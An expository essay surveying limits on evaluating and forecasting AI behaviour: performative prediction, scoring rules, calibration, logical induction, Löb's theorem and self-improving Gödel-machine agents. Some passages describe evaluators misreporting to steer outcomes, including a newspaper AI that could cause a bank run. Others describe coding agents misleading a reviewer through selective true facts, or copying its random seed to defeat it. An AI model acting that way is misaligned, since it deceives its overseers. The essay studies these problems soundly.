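Economists worried about such feedback long before machine learning. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the question to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a prediction can make it false. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that correct forecasts can exist, but they didn't show how to find such forecasts efficiently.

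Perdomo's method finds calibrated forecasts even if people's reactions to the forecasts are unknown and have sudden jumps. It starts with a forecasting algorithm that keeps its average errors small against any adversary. The algorithm makes n forecasts and receives the results, and the method combines its outputs into one predictor that chooses its forecasts at random. Combining them adds error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

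The forecasts are calibrated only with respect to a chosen set of tests. For example, the refund function with the sharp cutoff succeeds with probability 0.9 if its score is below 0.5 and 0.1 otherwise. An evaluator could toss a coin to score it either 0.49 or 0.51. The average score and the success rate would both be 50%, but the success rate when the score was 0.49 would be 90%. Perdomo also shows that calibrated forecasts can have the highest possible error. For the tool that succeeds with probability 0.1 + 0.8s, a constant score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but has the highest possible error.

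### Rewarding an evaluator for accuracy

Retraining corrects each score using past results, without accounting for how the next score will affect future results. An evaluator may behave differently if it can predict those effects and chooses the score that will earn it the most reward. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) ask whether such an evaluator would report a fixed point.

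A strictly proper scoring rule rewards forecasts so that an honest report has the highest expected reward, provided the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Penalising squared error is one such rule. For the refund function, the correct score of 0.5625 has an expected penalty of 0.2461. If the evaluator reports 0.545 instead, the function succeeds about 57.3% of the time. That report is wrong, but its expected penalty is lower, at 0.2455, because it makes the outcome slightly easier to predict.

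A small misreport can raise the expected score because misreporting by an amount d lowers the score by roughly d², while the resulting shift in the outcome can raise it in proportion to d. When d is small enough, the gain is larger than the loss. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the outcome's response to the report is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability that the best report is a fixed point, meaning it matches the actual probabilities it leads to, is zero, excluding reports at the edge of the range. In their simulations with five possible outcomes, the best reports were off by 0.10 on average, measured as the straight-line distance between the reported and actual probabilities. The simulated responses were linear, so real errors could be quite different.

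If there are only two outcomes, such as success and failure, and a known limit on how strongly the score affects the outcome, a better scoring rule can make the best report as accurate as anyone wants. But the stakes under such a rule vary enormously with the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues compare it to paying a human expert millions of dollars for forecasts near 2/3 and a few cents for forecasts near 1/2. They prove that every rule with this guarantee has a similar imbalance, which grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. A model trained this way might be much less accurate where the stakes are low.

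The rule would also reward the evaluator more for some fixed points than for others. In one example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points, because each would be correct if published. The rule gives the best score to either the highest or the lowest of them, so the AI may score best by announcing a 90% chance of a run and thereby causing one.

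A patch can fix a bug, do nothing or break something else. With three possible outcomes like these, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every way the score could influence the outcome at a given strength. When that influence is weak, the unavoidable error is at least proportional to it. A company that knew exactly how scores affected its patches might still find a rule that worked for them.

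Oesterheld and colleagues suggest changing what the evaluator optimises. If it treats the outcome probabilities as fixed while choosing its score, as in retraining, any score it settles on is a fixed point. It then has no incentive to steer the outcome. The starting score determines which fixed point it reaches. This makes the evaluator more honest, but it doesn't make the result good, as the two columns for the testing tool showed.

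A related problem arises when a company asks an evaluator how well each of several patches would perform, then merges the one with the highest score. The company never learns how the others would have done, so the evaluator can underrate a good patch whose results are hard to predict. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that a single predictor's conditional forecasts can't guarantee the best choice. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) gets around this result by making several predictors compete, so that one's gain is another's loss. A predictor then gains nothing by steering the company towards a patch whose results are easy to predict, because that makes its rivals' task easier too.

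### A correct prediction that nobody can announce

Philosophers have discussed a version of the contrarian patch since the 1960s as "the paradox of predictability". Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, describes a device with a red light and a green light. When it receives a prediction of which light it will turn on, it turns on the other one.

*Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) writes the problem as P = f(P), where P is the prediction and f is the response to it. For a device that shows a green light when the prediction is "red" and a red light when it is "green", this becomes P = not-P, which has no solution. More knowledge doesn't help. Suppose the predictor must answer, and says "red" whenever it can't find a consistent prediction. Everyone, including the predictor, can then work out that the light will be green. *The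 Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens, 2022) notes that the predictor can hold the correct prediction in its memory but can't reveal it without making it false.

Much of the recent debate is about physics. If the laws of nature fix the future, a being that knew those laws and the complete state of the universe should be able to predict what the device will do. Ismael replies that nothing inside the universe can know its complete state. Dorst argues that laws are summaries of everything that ever happens, including the future, so a predictor can't know them in advance if it is going to meet such a device. Whoever is right, the reviewer still has a problem with a contrarian patch, because the problem doesn't come from a lack of information.

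Michael Scriven, whose 1965 paper started much of the debate, argued that keeping the prediction secret wouldn't help, because someone who wants to be unpredictable could repeat the predictor's calculation and do the opposite. Lewis and Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that this assumes both the predictor and the avoider have time to finish their calculations. Each has to work out what the other will calculate. There may be an avoider with enough computing power to beat any given predictor, and a predictor with enough to beat any given avoider, but it doesn't follow that both can finish when they face each other.

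Rummens and Cuypers object that computing speed is irrelevant if the predictor has to reveal its answer at a set time before the action. They are right, but Lewis and Richardson were discussing a different case, in which the avoider has to work out the prediction for itself. An avoider can reverse a revealed verdict with one line of code, but if the verdict is secret, it may need enough computing power to run the whole evaluator.

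### Keeping scores from the policy

Secrecy can therefore protect an evaluator from policies that have too little time or information to reproduce its scores, but it doesn't restore a guarantee for every policy. Secrecy works best if nobody acts on the score. Once a company merges the patches its reviewer accepts, the coding agent can see which patches were accepted. Rummens points out that even secret use of a prediction can reveal it, because the agent may be able to infer the prediction from how the predictor interacts with it.

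Hiding a score from the policy also doesn't prevent effects that pass through other people. The loan applicant still pays the higher interest rate, and the testing tool still depends on engineers who have seen its score. Oesterheld and colleagues mention earlier proposals for predictors that forecast a situation they can't influence. A company could do something similar by withholding a random 5% of scores from everyone and rewarding the evaluator only for its accuracy on those, so that steering the outcome wouldn't increase its reward.

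But those scores would describe what happens when nobody sees them. Suppose that without a score, each engineer adopts the testing tool with probability 0.3. The tool then succeeds about 22% of the time, so 0.22 is the correct score if it stays hidden. If the company published it, each engineer would adopt the tool with probability 0.22, and its success rate would fall to about 12%.

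## How far can a computable learner get?

Training an evaluator doesn't exempt it from the diagonal argument. Once developers stop training a reward model, its weights are fixed, and an ordinary program turns a text into a score. If they keep training it, the learning procedure is also a program, which takes all the evaluator's inputs so far and returns the next score.

If a company retrains its reviewer every week, the argument so far shows only that each week's version misjudges some patch, possibly one so odd that the reviewer never comes across it. A learner can also discover the rule behind a long series of cases, which a fixed reviewer can't do. But in 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that no program can learn every rule that a program can follow.

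### A series that the learner never learns

Suppose a coding agent submits patches one at a time. Before each patch runs its tests, a learner gives the probability that it will pass, and then it sees the result. For any learner that is a program, these steps produce a series of results that it never learns to predict:

1. Run the learner on the results so far.
2. If it gives a pass more than a 50% chance, make the next result a fail. Otherwise, make it a pass.
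3. Return to step 1.

The steps form a program, so the series follows a definite rule, but the learner never gives the actual result more than a 50% chance.

The series can be very simple. A learner might estimate the chance of a pass as (k + 1)/(n + 2) after seeing k passes in n results. Its first forecast is 1/2, so the first result is a pass. Its next forecast is 2/3, so the second result is a fail. The next two forecasts are 1/2 and 3/5, so the next two results are a pass and a fail. The results alternate forever, while the forecasts get closer to 1/2. A better learner would also check for alternation, but the same steps would then produce a different series that it couldn't learn.

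Putnam was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to give inductive reasoning a formal basis. According to Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Putnam took Carnap's goal to be a "universal learning machine". Putnam's proof was more complicated than the one above, which follows Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*. Putnam's proof shows that a learner cannot meet two reasonable requirements at once, eventually detecting every computable pattern and being computable itself.

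### Combining every predictor

Log loss is a common measure of how badly a learner predicts. If the learner gave the actual result a probability of p, its loss is log₂(1/p) bits, which is 0 for a probability of 100%, 1 for 50% and 2 for 25%. In Putnam's series, the learner has a loss of at least one bit per patch, while a program that follows the rule has none, so after 1,000 patches the learner is at least 1,000 bits behind.

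A learner given a list of predictors can do nearly as well as the best of them. It starts by giving the predictors weights that add up to 1, and its forecast is the weighted average of theirs. After each result, it multiplies each predictor's weight by the probability that predictor gave to the result, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

If a predictor starts with weight w, the learner gives any series of results at least w times the probability that the predictor gives it. The learner's total log loss is therefore at most log₂(1/w) bits more than the predictor's. With 1,024 predictors and equal weights, the learner never falls more than 10 bits behind the best one, whether it sees a hundred patches or a million. This is true even if an adversary chooses the results.

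If the list included every computable predictor, the learner would eventually learn every computable rule. But by Putnam's argument, this learner can't be a program. Sterkenburg points out that if only programs are allowed as prediction methods, the learner that combines them all is therefore ruled out. No program can produce the list either, because it would have to identify which programs always return a forecast.

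A company could use a shorter list, such as all programs up to a certain length, each cut off after a minute per forecast. The combined learner would then be computable, but it would need far more than a minute per forecast. So it would not be on its own list, and neither would the program that generates the series it can't learn.

### Why approximations don't help

Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin tried to avoid this problem by also admitting programs that may stop giving output. A program can list all of these. Their total weight for a given series can't be computed exactly, but it can be approximated from below by running more programs for longer and adding up what they produce. The combination of all the listed programs can be approximated the same way, so it belongs to the class it combines.

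This seems to satisfy both of Putnam's requirements in a weaker form, but the approximation to a forecast can go up or down as the computation continues. A forecast is the weight for the results so far followed by a pass, divided by the weight for the results so far, and the approximations to both weights rise.

Sterkenburg uses another diagonal argument to show that the forecasts can't be approximated from below. If they could, a program could generate passes until the approximation showed that the forecast for another pass was above 50%, generate one fail, and then start on passes again. The forecast would always rise above 50% eventually, because a series that continues with only passes is computable, and the learner is supposed to learn every computable series. But the program's own series would also be computable, and the learner would fail to learn it, because it would give a pass more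 than 50% before each of infinitely many fails.

The forecasts are only limit computable, like the simplest reflective oracles. A company that wanted to use them would have to stop the calculation at some point. If a program set the stopping point, the result would be an ordinary computable learner, and Putnam's argument would apply to it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) similarly concludes that no computable approximation of Solomonoff prediction matches its long-run behaviour.

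Some people see Solomonoff's method as the best available compromise between the two requirements. Sterkenburg replies that it meets neither requirement and concludes that there is no universal prediction method. That conclusion seems correct for programs. Kusum's predictor does belong to the class it covers, but only because it uses a reflective oracle.

### Forecasts that make themselves wrong

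Putnam's learner has to identify the rule. Calibration is a less demanding goal. It requires only that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If half of all patches pass, a forecaster who says 50% every time is calibrated without knowing which ones will pass.

In 1985, David Oakes and Philip Dawid published examples in which even this is impossible. Suppose a patch passes if its forecast is below 0.5 and fails otherwise. The average forecast is then off by at least 0.5 in both groups. This happens to any forecaster whose forecasts are fully determined by the past, however it learns. According to *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013), Oakes and Dawid proved that no deterministic algorithm can be calibrated.

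As *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (2008) recounts, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can be calibrated on every series if it chooses its forecasts partly at random. This is consistent with the earlier result that randomising an evaluator doesn't restore its guarantee, because that guarantee requires being right on every case, while calibration only requires forecasts to match frequencies over many cases.

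### Ten rounds against an adversary

A simplified method shows how randomness helps. The forecaster has only two forecasts, "low", meaning that the chance of a pass is at most 50%, and "high", meaning that it is at least 50%. It keeps two totals:

- **a** is the number of passes after "low", minus half the number of times it has forecast "low".
- **b** is half the number of times it has forecast "high", minus the number of passes after "high".

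If a is 0 or less, at most half of the "low" patches have passed, so "low" has a good record. "High" also has a good record if b is 0 or less. The forecaster chooses "low" if a is 0 or less, and otherwise "high" if b is 0 or less. If both totals are positive, it chooses "low" with probability b/(a + b) and "high" with probability a/(a + b).

The adversary knows this method and all past results, so it can work out the probabilities. It makes the patch pass if "low" is at least as likely as "high", and fail otherwise. Ten rounds might go like this:

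| Round | Chance of "low" | Adversary's choice | Forecast | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | pass | low | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0% | fail | high | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 50% | pass | high | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0% | fail | high | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 50% | pass | low | 1 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 33% | fail | high | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 50% | pass | high | 1 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 33% | fail | low | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 50% | pass | low | 1 | 0.5 |
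| 10 | 33% | fail | high | 1 | 1 |

The forecaster chose "low" four times, and three of those patches passed. It chose "high" six times, and two passed. Each record is one result away from being acceptable, so a + b is 2. If the adversary had seen each forecast before choosing, every "low" patch would have passed and every "high" patch would have failed. Each of the ten rounds would then have added 0.5 to a or b, making a + b equal to 5.

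The gap widens with time. When both totals are positive, a pass raises a² by a + 0.25 with probability b/(a + b), and changes b² by −b + 0.25 with probability a/(a + b). The terms in a and b cancel on average, so the expected sum of the squares grows by 0.25. A fail reverses the signs of those terms, so they cancel again. The adversary's choice therefore doesn't affect the expected sum of the squares, which grows by at most 0.25 per round. After 10,000 rounds, a + b is at most about 71 on average, or 0.7% of the number of rounds. An adversary that sees the forecasts first can raise a + b to 5,000.

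Two forecasts are too few for most purposes. The forecaster can instead use a hundred narrow bands and randomise between neighbouring ones when no band has a good record. It then needs more rounds to become calibrated, because each band needs its own record.

### What the adversary must not see

Before it fixes the result, the adversary may know everything except how the current random choice comes out. So the method works only if the forecast stays secret until the patch's behaviour is decided, or if the patch can't react to the forecast.

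A contrarian patch may be able to get around this. If the reviewer's random number generator has a known starting value, the patch can run the same generator and get the same forecast. The reviewer is then deterministic as far as that patch is concerned, and the 1985 example applies again. A patch that reads its published score before acting has the same advantage, even if the reviewer tossed a real coin. Calibration by coin toss works much better for patches whose quality is fixed before review, such as those from an agent that has learned to exploit the reviewer's habits.

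If the adversary does see the forecast, the forecaster can still do well on a test without a sharp threshold. The examples of Oakes and Dawid depend on such a threshold at 0.5. A forecaster that alternates between forecasts just below and just above 0.5, like the evaluator that scored the refund function 0.49 or 0.51, passes any test that can't distinguish the two. *Predictions as statements and decisions* shows that forecasters can satisfy tests that change continuously with the forecast, even tests arbitrarily close to ones with a sharp threshold.

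A good calibration record proves little about a forecaster's knowledge. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* points out that, with these methods, a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can imitate an expert on calibration.

### A market in unproved statements

The forecasters above learn from results that arrive after each forecast. Many questions about programs are different, because the answer is already determined and the evaluator lacks only the time to work it out. Someone who doesn't know whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 can find out by calculating. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this kind of ignorance, because it requires anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 to be equally certain of everything that follows logically from it, including the value of that digit.

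*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents a program that gives a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises these probabilities day by day. The language can express claims about what programs will output, including this program itself.

They define good reasoning by comparing the probabilities to prices. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 70% is a price of 70 cents. A separate process publishes proofs as it finds them. Traders see the prices and buy or sell shares, subject to two limits:

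- **Time:** a trader must be a program whose running time on day n is at most some fixed power of n.
- **Continuity:** the amount a trader buys or sells must change continuously with the prices.

A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has paid at most $5 by then. Each later share costs 50 cents and is certain to be worth $1, so the trader's profits grow without limit.

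A market is a logical inductor if no trader that meets the two limits can exploit it. This is a strong requirement, because a trader can profit from any regularity it can spot unless the prices already reflect it. For example, every price must converge, because if one kept rising and falling without settling, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.

The inductor often learns patterns long before anyone proves the individual cases. For example, a very slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. Running the program on input n proves the claim for that input, but might take thousands of years. If the price of the claim for input n on day n were well below $1 for infinitely many n, a trader could keep buying at a discount and wait for the proofs, so the prices must approach $1. Similarly, if the digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the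 nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

The same reasoning applies to the halting problem. If a trader can quickly write down a series of programs that all halt, the inductor learns to expect them to halt, however long they take. If the programs run forever but no proof shows this, the inductor never becomes certain that they do, but it learns that they won't halt within any number of steps that a program can compute in advance.

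### A sentence about its own price

For each day n, consider a sentence that is true exactly if its own price on day n is below 80 cents. If the price is 60 cents, the sentence is true and a share is worth $1. If the price is 90 cents, the sentence is false and the share is worth nothing. A trader with a sharp cutoff at 80 cents could buy below it and sell at or above it, and would profit at any price.

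The continuity requirement rules out this trader. If a trader buys at one price and sells at another, there must be a price in between at which it does neither. In effect, traders can measure prices only to a limited precision, so they can't determine whether the sentence is true when the price is extremely close to 80 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price on day n approaches 80 cents as n grows, and that the same holds for any threshold between $0 and $1.

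The earlier argument about a text that refers to its own score still applies to the inductor, because the sentence is either true or false and a price of about 80 cents is off by about 20 or 80 cents. But the inductor's errors follow no pattern that a trader could use. If the prices were always just below 80 cents, every sentence would be true and a trader could profit by buying all of them. The share of true sentences so far therefore keeps returning close to 80%. After day n, anyone with enough computing power can calculate that day's price and learn whether the sentence was true. The inductor will eventually move the sentence's price to $1 or $0.

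Putnam's argument still applies. A computable rule determines whether each of these sentences is true, since someone can run the inductor and check the price, but the inductor never learns to apply this rule by day n. No trader can exploit that, because computing the exact price takes longer than its time limit allows. If a trader could simulate the inductor in time, it could work out whether the next sentence was true and trade accordingly, without looking at the market. So a logical inductor must be slower than the traders it has to withstand, just as a searcher with a time limit needs longer than the programs it tests.

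### The costs of logical induction

The algorithm needs an enormous amount of computation. Each day, it simulates a growing number of traders, limits how much each can lose, and combines them into a single firm. It then searches for prices at which the firm can gain at most a tiny amount, whichever statements turn out to be true. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that such prices exist, because the firm's trades are continuous. But the algorithm looks for them by trying sets of prices one after another, and it has to consider every combination of truth values that the published proofs allow, which is about 10^30 combinations for a hundred unrelated statements.

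A logical inductor's guarantees are also about the long run. Someone could replace every price on the first billion days with 50 cents, and the result would still be a logical inductor, since no trader could make more than a limited profit in that time. The definition therefore guarantees nothing about the price of a particular statement on a particular day. A company using a logical inductor to review patches would know that it eventually does well on any pattern simple enough for a trader to find, but wouldn't know how long that would take.

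Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that convergence may be slow and describe the algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They also note that it doesn't choose which questions to work on. A reviewer with ten minutes for a patch would need to use them on that patch, while the algorithm divides its computation among all the statements it assigns probabilities to.

### Estimates from informal arguments

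A logical inductor relies on a type of argument only after arguments of that type have made good predictions. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu hope to find an evaluator that can recognise a good argument by reading it, which they call a heuristic estimator in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. A heuristic estimator always gives a best guess at a statement's probability from the arguments it has been given, whereas a proof checker needs a complete proof before it can give a verdict.

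Their main example is about twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A whole number near N is prime with probability roughly 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would be true with probability roughly 1/(ln N)². Near 10,000 this is about 1 in 85, so there should be about one pair between 10,000 and 10,100. The same estimate suggests that there are infinitely many twin primes, which nobody has proved.

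The same argument would predict infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1. That prediction fails once we notice that one of any two consecutive numbers is even. For twin primes, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%. Each new argument can overturn earlier ones, so the estimator has to weigh all of them together.

This approach could help with rare failures. Suppose a program fails on one input in 2^256. Finding a failure by testing random inputs would take about 2^256 attempts, but someone reading the program might notice that it fails only if 256 unrelated bits are all 1. However, bits that seem unrelated may be related. In one small circuit from the paper, treating every part as independent gives a 47% chance that the output is 1, but the real chance is 25% because two of the parts share an input.

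Valid arguments can also make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the estimator has no information about them, so it estimates their sum at 0. Someone then proves that A is +1, which raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, and the error has grown from 1 to 2. Similarly, a coding agent that chooses which true facts about its patch to show the evaluator may be able to mislead the evaluator without saying anything false.

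Christiano, Neyman and Xu list six properties that a good estimator should have, such as respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments. They knew of no estimator with all six. They also consider several senses in which an estimator could be complete, and no estimator can be complete in the strongest one, which requires that for every true statement, some set of arguments brings its probability as close to 1 as you like and no further argument can lower it again.

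To see why, take a sentence G that is true exactly if no arguments can permanently convince the estimator of G in this way. If some arguments could, G would be false and its negation would be true. Other arguments would then permanently convince a complete estimator of the negation. Given both sets of arguments, the estimator would have to assign G and its negation probabilities close to 1, which is impossible if the two probabilities add up to 1. So no arguments can permanently convince it of G, which means that G is true and the estimator is incomplete.

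The paper also applies the diagonal argument to a weaker completeness requirement, in which supporters of a true statement can always bring its probability back up to nearly 1 after hearing the objections. This use of the argument seems to have a gap. An estimator that always follows the longest argument it has seen meets the weaker requirement, because supporters can always produce a longer one. Such an estimator would be useless, but it shows that self-reference alone doesn't rule out the weaker requirement.

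A more modest goal is that arguments should never permanently drive the probability of a true statement to 0. Christiano, Neyman and Xu call this soundness, although it differs from the soundness of a reviewer that never approves a bad patch. They know of no diagonal argument against this more modest goal. They suggest that the estimator's probability for some self-referential sentences could keep rising and falling as new arguments arrive.

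### Small errors over many cases

Learning gives up exactness on each case in exchange for a small average error over many cases. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm a single mistake can do. The learner that combines 1,024 predictors loses at most 10 bits more than the best of them, which averages a hundred-thousandth of a bit per patch over a million patches. But the entire 10 bits can fall on one patch. This happens if the best predictor is certain that a patch will fail, the combined learner gives failure a chance of only 1 in 1,024, and the patch fails. The guarantee still holds even if that patch deletes the customer database.

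The bargain also depends on the forecaster observing every outcome, a condition that *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* stresses and that game theorists call full monitoring. A code reviewer often can't see how a patch it rejected would have performed, because the company never merges it. The reviewer could therefore keep rejecting one kind of good patch indefinitely without finding out that it was wrong. To catch such mistakes, the company would have to test some of the rejected patches.

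## Does learned judgment avoid the limits on proving oneself trustworthy?

A patch that makes the reviewer worse can do lasting damage, because the company will rely on the new reviewer's verdicts from then on. A cautious company could require a formal proof that each patch is an improvement. If the axioms are true, every proven improvement is real. This works well until a patch replaces the program that checks the proofs.

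### What a formal system can't prove about itself

Let T be a formal system, a set of axioms and rules whose proofs a program can check. Suppose T includes basic arithmetic, so it can describe programs and proofs, including proofs in T. T ⊢ A means that T proves the statement A, T ⊬ A means that it doesn't, and □A is the statement that A has a proof in T.

T is consistent if it never proves a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, shows that a consistent T can't prove its own consistency:

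T ⊬ ¬□(0 = 1)

An inconsistent system proves every statement, including the statement that it is consistent, so such a proof wouldn't be good evidence anyway.

Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955:

If T ⊢ □A → A, then T ⊢ A

The statement □A → A means that if T proves A, then A is true. We would like this to hold for every A if T is to be trustworthy. But by Löb's theorem, T can prove □A → A for a particular A only if it can also prove A. When A is "0 = 1", □A → A means that T is consistent. So if T proved its own consistency, it would also prove 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

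The proof uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "If T proves S, then A". The template trick from earlier produces such a sentence.

1. Suppose T proves S. Then T also proves "If T proves S, then A". Since anyone can check a proof of S mechanically, T proves that T proves S as well. Together these give a proof of A.
2. The reasoning in step 1 is simple enough to carry out within T, so T proves "If T proves S, then T proves A".
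3. By assumption, T proves "If T proves A, then A". So T proves "If T proves S, then A", which is equivalent to S. T has therefore proved S.
4. By step 1, T proves A.

### Why a proof-based reviewer rejects its own copy

Suppose a reviewer accepts a change to the refund function only if it comes with a proof in T that the new function never overpays a customer. An engineer proposes a faster reviewer that follows the same rule. Before accepting it, the old reviewer requires a proof in T that the new one will never let an overpaying function through. The new reviewer accepts any function that comes with a proof, so T has to prove the following for every function x:

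*If T proves that x never overpays, then x never overpays.*

By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that x never overpays, even if x pays every customer double. A consistent T can't prove that, because running x on a single order is enough to prove the opposite. So no suitable proof exists, and the old reviewer rejects the new one, even if the new one is an exact copy of the old.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 for agents that build their own successors and called it the Löbian obstacle. Moser and colleagues place it in a line of research on how an agent can reason about its successors without becoming inconsistent or too conservative.

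One way around the obstacle is to give the old reviewer a stronger system, such as T plus the axiom that everything T proves is true. It can then approve a new reviewer that uses T, but the new reviewer can't approve another one that uses T. If the company starts with ten such axioms, each stating that everything provable from T and the earlier axioms is true, it can replace its reviewer ten times, each time with one that uses a weaker system. The tenth replacement uses only T, so it can't approve another reviewer that uses T.

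The company could also accept any new reviewer that provably gives the same verdicts as the old one. T can prove this about an exact copy. This rule allows the new reviewer to be faster, but not to accept anything the old one would have rejected.

Engineers can still trust T. Most mathematicians believe that arithmetic is consistent, although arithmetic can't prove it, because they have other reasons, such as understanding what the axioms mean. Engineers can approve the new reviewer for the same reasons.

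### The Gödel machine

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite increases its expected utility. Its axioms describe its code, its hardware, its goals and known facts about its environment, including probabilities. While doing its ordinary work, it searches for a proof that switching to some new code is better than keeping the current code and continuing to search.

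The comparison covers everything the machine would do afterwards, including later rewrites. Zhang and colleagues note that this removes the need for separate proofs about improving the program, improving the improver, and so on.

The Gödel machine's proof checker is a total evaluator because it reads a finite proof line by line and then accepts or rejects it. It is also sound if the axioms are true. Moser and colleagues argue that it can't be complete, and that any fixed checker of this kind misses infinitely many real improvements.

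Their argument uses the simple score from Theorem 1, under which q is an improvement on p if q prints 1 and p doesn't. It can be spelled out as follows:

1. A program can list every improvement the checker could ever accept, by going through all possible texts and testing each one as a proof.
2. Suppose this list contained every real improvement. Take any program m. Let p be the program that runs m and then prints 1, and let q be a program that prints 1 immediately.
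3. If m halts, we can find this out by running it. If m never halts, p never prints 1, so q is an improvement on p and this pair will eventually appear on the list.
4. By running m and the list side by side, we could therefore always determine whether m halts, which is impossible.

The list must therefore omit infinitely many real improvements, because if it omitted only finitely many, someone could add them by hand and the same contradiction would follow.

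A checker can verify what the contrarian policy does, so this policy is not one of the missing cases. Suppose a program comes with a purported proof that it prints 1, and it prints 1 exactly when the checker rejects that proof. A sound checker has to reject it, so the program prints 1. But a complete record of this run, including the rejection, is another proof that the program prints 1. The checker can accept this second proof because the program's output depends only on whether the checker rejects the first.

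The improvements missed in Moser and colleagues' argument all replace a program that runs forever but can't be proved to do so. A company whose refund function never responded would probably replace it without waiting for a proof that it would run forever. The difficulty of finding useful proofs is a bigger problem in practice. For example, nobody knows how to define "better" precisely enough to prove that a patch has retrained a neural network to give better verdicts.

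### Replacing proofs with test scores

Later systems named after the Gödel machine do not use its proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine, from 2025, is a coding agent that edits its own code, tests the result on a benchmark, and keeps an archive of variants to edit further.

The Huxley Gödel Machine uses the same kind of archive but chooses differently which variant to edit next. A variant's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be, so the search pools each variant's results with those of all its descendants. Suppose one agent solves 6 of 10 tasks and its descendants solve 30 of 90, while another solves 5 of 10 and its descendants solve 60 of 90. The pooled rates are 36% and 65%, so the search favours the second agent. As Iacob and colleagues recount, a device that reported the true rate for every variant would be enough to implement a Gödel machine, under certain assumptions,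 but the real search has only estimates.

Neither system has to prove anything about its successors, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise. But a variant can score higher by luck, and in both systems the benchmark stays the same as the agents improve. Two newer systems each deal with one of these problems.

### An allowance for mistakes

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, accept a change only if it comes with a statistical certificate, and they limit the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement. They first posted the paper in October 2025 and have since revised it. The procedure has five steps:

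1. Propose a change and, if desired, try it out on development data.
2. Freeze the new version, the current version, the scoring rule and the statistical test.
3. Set aside part of a total risk allowance for this attempt, before looking at any new evidence. If the total is 5%, attempt number k might get 5%/(k(k + 1)), which is 2.5% for the first attempt, 0.83% for the second and 0.42% for the third. These amounts never add up to more than 5%.
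4. Compare the two versions on fresh, randomly chosen cases, and install the new one only if it passes the test at that level.
5. Count the allowance as spent, even if the new version fails.

Each attempt's chance of installing a change that isn't an improvement is at most its share of the 5% allowance, so the chance of ever installing one is at most 5%, even if later proposals depend on earlier results.

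One of the tests works like a series of bets. The bettor starts with $1 and, before each case, stakes a fixed fraction of the money on the new version doing better. If the new version is no better, the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $40 is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The company can therefore install the first candidate as soon as the money reaches $40, and can check as often as it likes. Logical induction uses a similar principle, since its traders can profit only if the prices are wrong.

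The certificates cover only the score the company has declared. Wu and colleagues also put the evaluator, the test data, the certificate code and the record of the allowance in a protected layer that no candidate may change. A patch to the reviewer's own testing procedure would need a separate justification.

### What the certificates cost

Wu and colleagues tried the procedure on a small network that sorts images into 100 categories. In each round, they continued training it at three different learning rates and tested the most promising result on 25,000 random draws from a fixed pool of images. In the first round, the new version alone was right on 3,941 draws, and the old version alone on 954. If the two were equally good, a result this lopsided would have a probability of about 2 × 10^−427, so the new version passed.

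The second candidate started from the version just installed. It looked 0.43 percentage points better on the development images, but on the new draws it won 401 times and lost 405, so the current version stayed. On a separate set of images, the first update raised accuracy from 65.36% to 77.35%, and the rejected candidate would have raised it only to 77.39%.

This shows that the procedure can be carried out, but two decisions are too few to show how often it makes mistakes, so Wu and colleagues ran simulations. In one, a system tuned a method for computing integrals in 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. When it accepted any change that looked better on eight test cases, 76.5% of runs installed at least one change that wasn't an improvement. With the certificates, none did. But the final success rate was only slightly higher, at 77.7% instead of 75.8%, and the procedure needed almost nine times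 as many test cases. A simpler rule that allowed a 5% risk on every attempt also made no mistakes and needed slightly fewer test cases than the certificates did.

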